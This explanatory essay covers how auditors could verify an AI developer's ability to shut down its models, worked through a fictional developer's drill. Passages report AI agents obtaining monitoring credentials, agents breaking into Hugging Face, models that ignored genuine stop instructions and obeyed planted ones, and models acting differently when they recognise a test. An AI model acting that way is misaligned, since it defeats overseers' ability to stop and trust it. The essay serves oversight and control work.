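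State certification counters this by giving the firm more to lose. If the firm earns $10 million a year from all its clients and would lose a year's income along with its certificate, a 3% chance of the state discovering a lenient report gives it an expected loss of $300,000, which is too little to outweigh the $600,000. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $1 million, and the firm does better financially by reporting honestly. Certification therefore depends on the state having a reasonable chance of catching bad audits, for example by sending a second team to repeat a sample of shutdown tests. Misconduct reports would help, but because of confidentiality, few people will be able to compare an audit report with the systems it describes.

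A more direct solution is for the state to assign auditors, as the November report suggests considering, so that an unhappy developer can't replace a strict one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Evaluators could also publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report and criticise its redactions. Under state assignment or shared funding, auditors might instead try to please whoever distributes the work or the money.

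Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI draft, do not depend on developers for business. Congress or a state could also give them legal powers of entry that private auditors lack. But the government recruits from the same small pool of experts as the companies, usually at lower pay, and an evaluator who hopes to join a developer later has a reason to be lenient. Elected officials may also press evaluators to be harsh or lenient.

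| Arrangement | Effect on access | Main pressure on the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Depends on the contract or statute | Winning the next contract |
| State certifies, developer pays | No wider under SB 813 | The same, against the fear of losing certification |
| State assigns, or a pooled fund pays | Developer can't pick the least curious auditor | Pleasing the officials or the fund |
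| Government supplies evaluators | Can include legal powers of entry | Politics and future jobs |
| Verifiers work on site | Frequent contact with staff and systems | Familiarity, and the client's fees if it pays |

### Verifiers inside the company

Verifiers could work on site under any of these payment arrangements. The main benefit is that they could see how a company behaves between formal audits. At OpenAI, an on-site verifier who had heard in May that agents were exchanging messages might have objected when the company restarted its tests on 7 July. A visiting auditor could have read about that decision only months later, if anyone had written it down.

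To be useful in this way, on-site verifiers would need access to incident channels and a right to report concerns outside the company. Newsom's order mentions neither, and it doesn't specify who would pay the verifiers. If they lacked those rights, a developer could limit them to a desk and a monthly presentation. Verifiers who share an office with engineers for years may also come to accept their explanations too easily. Rotating the staff would reduce this danger, but each new team would have to learn complicated systems from the beginning.

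Supporters of closer oversight point to other industries. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a federal proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also notes that the Pentagon stations staff from its Defense Contract Management Agency in contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the testing and auditing needed for frontier models to the regulation of aircraft.

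These precedents are good evidence that companies with valuable secrets can work with outsiders on their premises. They are stronger evidence for using government evaluators than for the order's design, because the Pentagon's staff work for the government, while the order would embed organizations that may be private. They don't show whether resident examiners find more faults than visiting ones, or whether assigned auditors are stricter than hired ones.

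The committee's examples come from software. In the 1980s, an audit of American Airlines' booking system found that it listed the company's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended the practice to Congress, and regulators later restricted it. The committee observed that audits of AI systems have often followed journalism or public complaints. An audit of an AI company's shutdown switch can't wait for complaints, because customers have no way to notice that the switch doesn't cover a research cluster, whereas travel agents could see the order of the flights on their screens.

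## What an auditor could check, with a worked example

An auditor checking a shutdown capability has to determine what the developer must be able to stop, find out where it is running, and watch the developer try to stop it. Each step can make the capability look better than it is.

Cedar, an invented developer, earns $50 billion a year and has 12,000 running copies of its main model. Each copy is one set of weights loaded onto a group of eight chips. Cedar owns or rents the machines that run 11,500 of the copies, and the other 500 run in data centres that its customers control. Suppose a law copies SB 1047's duty and requires Cedar to be able to promptly stop training the model and running every copy it controls.

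### How much access the auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues give an audit length, a kind of access and a cost for each of their four levels of assurance. The costs are very uncertain and cover a whole safety audit, not just shutdown.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of the model, an organisation chart, written statements | Gaps between documents and practice |
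| Moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Computing records, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample |
| High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every system, process and decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

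Cedar's auditor needs at least the moderate level, because at the limited level it would have to rely on Cedar's own list of running copies. The methods that Brundage and colleagues list for the moderate level don't include watching a shutdown, so a contract or statute would have to give the auditor the right to watch one.

Cedar might refuse some requests, for example to protect a customer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If Cedar won't show the records of one cluster, the auditor could count every copy in that cluster as still running.

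### Deciding what has to stop

The auditor starts with the statute, Cedar's safety framework, and Cedar's contracts with customers and cloud companies. Cedar has to supply the contracts unredacted, because a single clause may determine who controls a copy of the model.

Cedar's contracts let it tell customers to stop the 500 copies in their data centres, but give it no technical means of stopping them. SB 1047 did not define control, so a lawyer could argue either that a right to give orders amounts to control or that a developer controls only what it can switch off itself. The auditor should therefore report one count that includes the 500 copies and one that excludes them.

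Cedar's auditor should ask for a list of every model before agreeing to test one, because it is easy to examine only the best-known model. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". A developer may also be running research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for one customer, and earlier versions saved during training. OpenAI's staff overlooked one such version in July 2026. Because the duty also covers training, the auditor should have Cedar pause a training run and check that the chips have stopped working on it.

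### Finding every copy

Cedar's list shows 11,440 copies on its own machines and 500 at customers' sites. The auditor could pick entries from the list and confirm that each copy is running, but this would only show that the listed copies exist. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on evidence for auditors of public companies, treats existence and completeness as separate claims. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from other records and check whether the copies they show are on the list.

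The auditor could start with hardware records. Cedar owns or rents 100,000 suitable chips, and its documents show 8,000 of them doing other work, which leaves 92,000. The 11,440 listed copies need 91,520, at eight chips each. The remaining 480 chips could run 60 more copies. When the auditor asks about them, Cedar discovers that a testing team has been running 60 copies without registering them.

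The auditor needs purchase records, cloud bills, network records and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting and warn that it is technically difficult. If Cedar's records are accurate only to within 1%, the check could miss 1,000 chips, enough for 125 copies.

Cloud bills seem more trustworthy because another company produces them, but the auditor usually gets them from the developer. The PCAOB standard tells auditors to check whether a company has modified electronic information it received from outside, or to test its controls over that information. The auditor could more simply ask the cloud company to send its records directly.

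### Reaching someone who can order a stop

Cedar's shutdown procedure requires approval from two of six named executives. The auditor compares the names with the on-call rota and checks that the engineers who would carry out the order have working credentials.

The auditor should also interview these people, but under the PCAOB standard, asking a company's staff is not enough to show that a control works. An engineer may sincerely describe a procedure that fails because an executive has changed phone numbers, which a timed call would reveal. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, which the US standards agency published in 2006, suggests testing whether staff can complete a chain of phone calls within a set time. The *Information System Contingency Plan (ISCP) Exercise Handbook* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, tells staff to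 verify the names and numbers in the chain, and to record a deficiency if a participant arrives without a copy of the plan.

A call that the executives expect is weak evidence of how they normally respond. Suppose Cedar agrees to a test within a two-week period, and the auditor chooses 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The executives know that a call during those two weeks is probably a drill, so they may answer faster than usual. To measure their normal response, the auditor would need Cedar's permission to call without warning, or the phone records from past incidents.

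### Inspecting the switch

The auditor then traces how a stop command gets from an engineer to the servers. This requires access to the code, the settings and the list of accounts that can change them.

An emergency might disable the mechanism for shutting down a model. On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service overloaded the control plane, the software that engineers use to manage servers, in most of OpenAI's large clusters. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the service, and the overload had locked them out of it, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. Full recovery took more than four hours. A stop command that depended on the same control plane could have failed, even if some copies of the model were still running. OpenAI promised to build emergency access that would work in any circumstances, and an auditor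 could ask to see staff use it.

The model's agents might also interfere with the switch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring sensors, so Cedar's auditor should check whether agents can use any account that can alter the switch. The auditor should also look for indirect access, because a coding agent may have no rights over the switch but be able to edit the program that grants those rights, or the file that lists which servers to stop.

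Cedar might also offer evidence that its agents stop when told to, which is useful but doesn't show that the switch works. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions to stop into records of software tasks and tested how seven current models responded. The models usually complied, but none did so in every scenario, and some carried on even after confirming that the instruction was genuine. When the models had no way to check who had sent an instruction, they ignored more of the genuine ones, and some obeyed false ones planted in files. These failures are another reason to make the switch independent of the model's replies.

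### The timed test

NIST distinguishes between exercises and tests. In a tabletop exercise, staff discuss what they would do in an emergency. In a functional exercise, they carry out their roles in a simulation. A test measures how real systems perform under conditions as close as possible to normal operation.

CMS bases the type of exercise on how much harm an outage would do. A discussion is enough for low-impact systems, but high-impact systems need a full-scale exercise. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model runs in hospitals and banks should do more than talk through a shutdown.

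At 2 a.m., the auditor tells Cedar's duty engineer to treat the model as out of control. The engineer takes 20 minutes to get approval from two executives. The stop command takes 15 minutes to take effect across the data centres, and staff spend another 25 minutes confirming the result. Throughout the test, the auditor watches the staff, keeps a separate record of the times, and sends requests to the model from accounts that Cedar can't tell apart from ordinary customers' accounts.

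The PCAOB standard notes that watching people work provides evidence only about that moment, and that people may act differently when watched. Cedar might also have put its best engineer on duty for both weeks. The auditor can partly correct for this by comparing the test with logs of real incidents, which staff handled with no auditor watching.

### Confirming that everything stopped

At the end of the hour, Cedar's dashboard shows no running copies. The auditor shouldn't rely on it, because the dashboard and the stop command use the same list of servers. If a server is missing from the list, the command won't stop the copies running on it and the dashboard won't show them.

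The auditor's own requests now fail on every route, which confirms only that customers have lost access. Usage logs directly from the cloud companies are better evidence. In Cedar's own buildings, the auditor can use power and network readings, although a chip moved to other work may produce readings much like those from a chip still running the model.

These records show that 400 chips are still busy. Engineers trace them to 50 copies run by the testing team, which starts its copies with a separate program that the stop command doesn't reach. The command has stopped 11,450 copies, and its success rate depends on which copies the auditor counts.

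| Copies counted | Number | Stopped | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's original list, without customers' copies | 11,440 | 11,440 | 100% |
| All copies on Cedar's machines | 11,500 | 11,450 | 99.6% |
| All copies, including customers' | 12,000 | 11,450 | 95.4% |

All 11,440 copies on Cedar's list stopped, so the test would have looked perfect if the auditor had accepted the list as complete. Ten of the unregistered copies also stopped.

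Neither 99.6% nor 95.4% is a full shutdown. Cedar failed to stop 50 copies, or 550 if the customers' copies are within its control. A single copy is enough to keep an agent working. The auditor should therefore report the number and location of the remaining copies, since a reader could mistake "99.6%" for a pass.

### Restarting the model and warning customers

Restarting a model can cause a second outage. When a Google system failed on 12 June 2025, engineers disabled the faulty part within 40 minutes, according to Google's account, reposted by its cloud customer Ventrata. But in some larger regions, so many tasks restarted at once that they overloaded a database they relied on. OpenAI had a similar problem in December 2024, when many services tried at the same time to download what they needed.

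The auditor should check that Cedar restarts its copies in stages, and read the log to see who approved each stage. Approving a restart is easier after a drill because nothing was wrong with the model. After a real emergency, someone has to establish that the cause is gone, which OpenAI's staff had not done when they resumed tests on 7 July. The auditor can ask the people who approve restarts what evidence they would want, but they may be less careful when deciding under pressure.

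Before the stop, Cedar sent a warning to 40 critical customers, and its log records all 40 messages as delivered. The auditor phones ten of the customers and learns that three of the messages went to people who no longer worked there. The auditor needs contact details and permission to call, but the calls can uncover problems that don't appear in the log.

The auditor should also ask how long each customer can manage without the model. CMS requires a system's owner to set a "maximum tolerable downtime" before an exercise. If a hospital can manage without the model for only 30 minutes, a one-hour shutdown is too long unless the hospital has a backup.

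### Is an hour prompt?

Cedar took an hour, but the copies that responded had all stopped after 35 minutes. Staff spent the remaining 25 minutes finding out whether the command had worked. A law could sensibly set separate time limits for stopping the model and for confirming that it has stopped.

Google's 40 minutes included diagnosing the problem and preparing the emergency control, whereas Cedar's hour began only after someone had declared an emergency. But Cedar had to stop an entire service, while Google disabled only part of one. Cedar was quick compared with OpenAI, which in July 2026 took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its test runs.

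An hour could still be too slow if a model is attacking other computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged roughly 160 recorded actions an hour, and any one of those could be the most damaging.

Authorisation is probably the easiest part to shorten. Cedar could let the duty engineer stop the model alone and have executives review the decision afterwards. This would save most of the 20 minutes but lead to more unnecessary shutdowns.

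An auditor could reasonably conclude that the 11,450 copies that stopped did so promptly. But Cedar has not shown that it can stop the 50 copies that the command never reached.

### What a year of perfect drills would prove

Suppose Cedar repairs the fault and then holds a complete drill every month for a year. In all twelve drills, every copy it controls stops on time.

If p is the chance that a shutdown fails, and the drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A switch that fails 22% of the time would pass twelve drills in a row with probability 0.78^12, or about 5%. Twelve successful drills therefore rule out only failure rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence. A yearly audit may include only one test, and a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the same confidence.

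Quality Digest gives the formula for the number of faultless tests needed as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the level of confidence and R is the reliability the tester wants to demonstrate. If both are 95%, n is about 58.4, so Cedar would need 59 faultless drills to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. At one drill a month, that would take almost five years. If one drill failed, Cedar would need 93 in total, including the failure.

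Even these figures are too optimistic if the drills aren't independent. Suppose Cedar always tests on a quiet morning with the same staff, but the switch fails only when the network is overloaded. Every drill would then miss the fault, however many Cedar ran.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what a cautious assessor can conclude when tests may be related, using nuclear power plants and self-driving cars as examples. They found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, a long run of successes can eventually reduce that confidence. This can happen because an unreliable system whose failures come in clusters can also go a long time without one. In some cases, the assessor would be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

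Cedar would therefore learn more by varying its drills than by repeating the same one. It could hold one on a public holiday, another when an executive is unreachable, and a third when the control plane is under heavy load. The PCAOB standard supports this, since it says that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

Cedar's systems would also change a lot over 59 monthly drills. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that they lapse when important assumptions no longer hold. For Cedar, that could happen when it adds a cluster, changes the stop control, or starts offering the model through another cloud company. Early drills would then reveal little about the current switch. Regular drills are still worth running because they find faults, even if they can't prove that failures are rare.

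### Weighing a complete test against a partial one

A complete stop lasting an hour would cost Cedar at most about $5.7 million in sales, if sales are even throughout the year. The actual loss should be smaller, because some customers will send their requests later and fewer people work at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Twelve complete tests a year would cost up to $68 million, about 0.14% of Cedar's revenue.

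These figures leave out customers' own losses and the danger of a bad restart. If Cedar's test led to an outage as long as OpenAI's in December 2024, the sales at stake would rise to about $25 million.

A partial test is much cheaper. Suppose Cedar divides its copies into 20 equal groups and stops one group for an hour. This puts about $285,000 of sales at stake, though the other groups can take over some of the work. But if all 50 faulty copies are in one group, testing one group at random has only a 5% chance of finding them. Cedar would have to test every group in turn to be sure of including them.

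The auditor could instead stop a random sample of individual copies. A sample of 59 would have only about a 23% chance of including at least one of the 50 faulty copies, and the auditor would need to sample about 670 for a 95% chance. The PCAOB standard suggests examining every item when an auditor can automate the check effectively. Cedar could write a program to check whether each server is connected to the stop control, without stopping anything. The program would have found the testing team's servers if it covered every server in the hardware records, not just those on Cedar's list. This check wouldn't prove that a connected server stops when it should.

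Partial tests can also miss faults that appear only at full scale. Before the December 2024 outage, OpenAI tried its monitoring service on a small test cluster and found no problem, because the fault affected only clusters above a certain size.

CMS requires an exercise every year and a technical test at least every other year. Cedar could similarly test its groups in rotation and stop everything once every two years. The complete test would risk up to about $2.9 million in sales per year, less than 0.01% of revenue. That seems reasonable for a company of Cedar's size, as long as hospitals and other critical customers have a backup during the test.

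NIST advises against scheduling disruptive tests at peak periods, but notes that fewer staff are available during holidays. In a shutdown drill, however, the auditor partly wants to test how the developer copes with a shortage of staff.

NIST also recommends combining tests with ordinary operations. When Cedar retires an old model, it has to switch off every copy anyway, so an auditor could time the process at almost no extra cost. This would test the list of copies and the switch at full scale, but not whether staff can be reached by phone at night.

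### What an auditor can and can't verify

| Claim | Can an auditor verify it? |
|---|---|
| Two executives approved the test within 20 minutes | Yes |
| Requests failed on every route the auditor tried | Yes |
| 11,450 copies stopped within 35 minutes | Yes, with reliable usage records |
| Cedar's list of copies is complete | In part, if Cedar has declared all its machines |
| Agents can't alter the switch | In part, because there may be an indirect route |
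| The next shutdown will work | In part, and only while the system stays much the same |
| Customers can cope without the model | In part, by asking a sample of them |
| No undiscovered copies exist | No |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | No |
| Executives would order a costly shutdown | No |
| A model that recognises a test would behave the same way in an emergency | No |

The auditor can look for unlisted copies on the machines that Cedar has declared, but a copy needs only eight chips and could be running somewhere else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which discusses the related problem of how governments could detect forbidden AI research, describes computing capacity equal to about eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, as small enough to be effectively undetectable.

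As partial remedies, Scher suggests that companies have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden research is taking place, and that governments protect and reward whistleblowers. For a shutdown audit, the employees could state that they know of no unlisted copies. This would make it harder for a company to hide a copy, but it wouldn't help if an intruder or an agent had made one without any employee knowing.

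Theft is also hard to rule out, and Cedar could comply fully with its legal duty while a stolen copy kept running. An auditor can check how Cedar protects its weights and look for large, unexplained transfers of data. But finding none doesn't prove that nobody stole the weights, since a skilled thief may have altered the logs. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and think there are probably many more cases the public doesn't know about.

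The drill gives little evidence of whether executives would order a real shutdown, because they approved it knowing that the model would be back within hours. In an emergency, they might have to risk up to $137 million of sales a day on uncertain evidence, without knowing when the model could return. An auditor can examine how they handled past alerts and whether their bonuses depend on keeping the service running. Cedar could also commit in writing to shut down the model under specific conditions, but someone would still have to decide whether those conditions had been met.

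A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, so good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of what it would do in an emergency. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise tests based on real developers' conversations than tests based on standard benchmarks. More realistic tests should help, but an auditor can't be certain that a model took a test for a real situation. This uncertainty seriously weakens claims that a model will stop when asked or will leave the switch alone. It matters less if the switch works without the model's cooperation and the model has no means of interfering with it.
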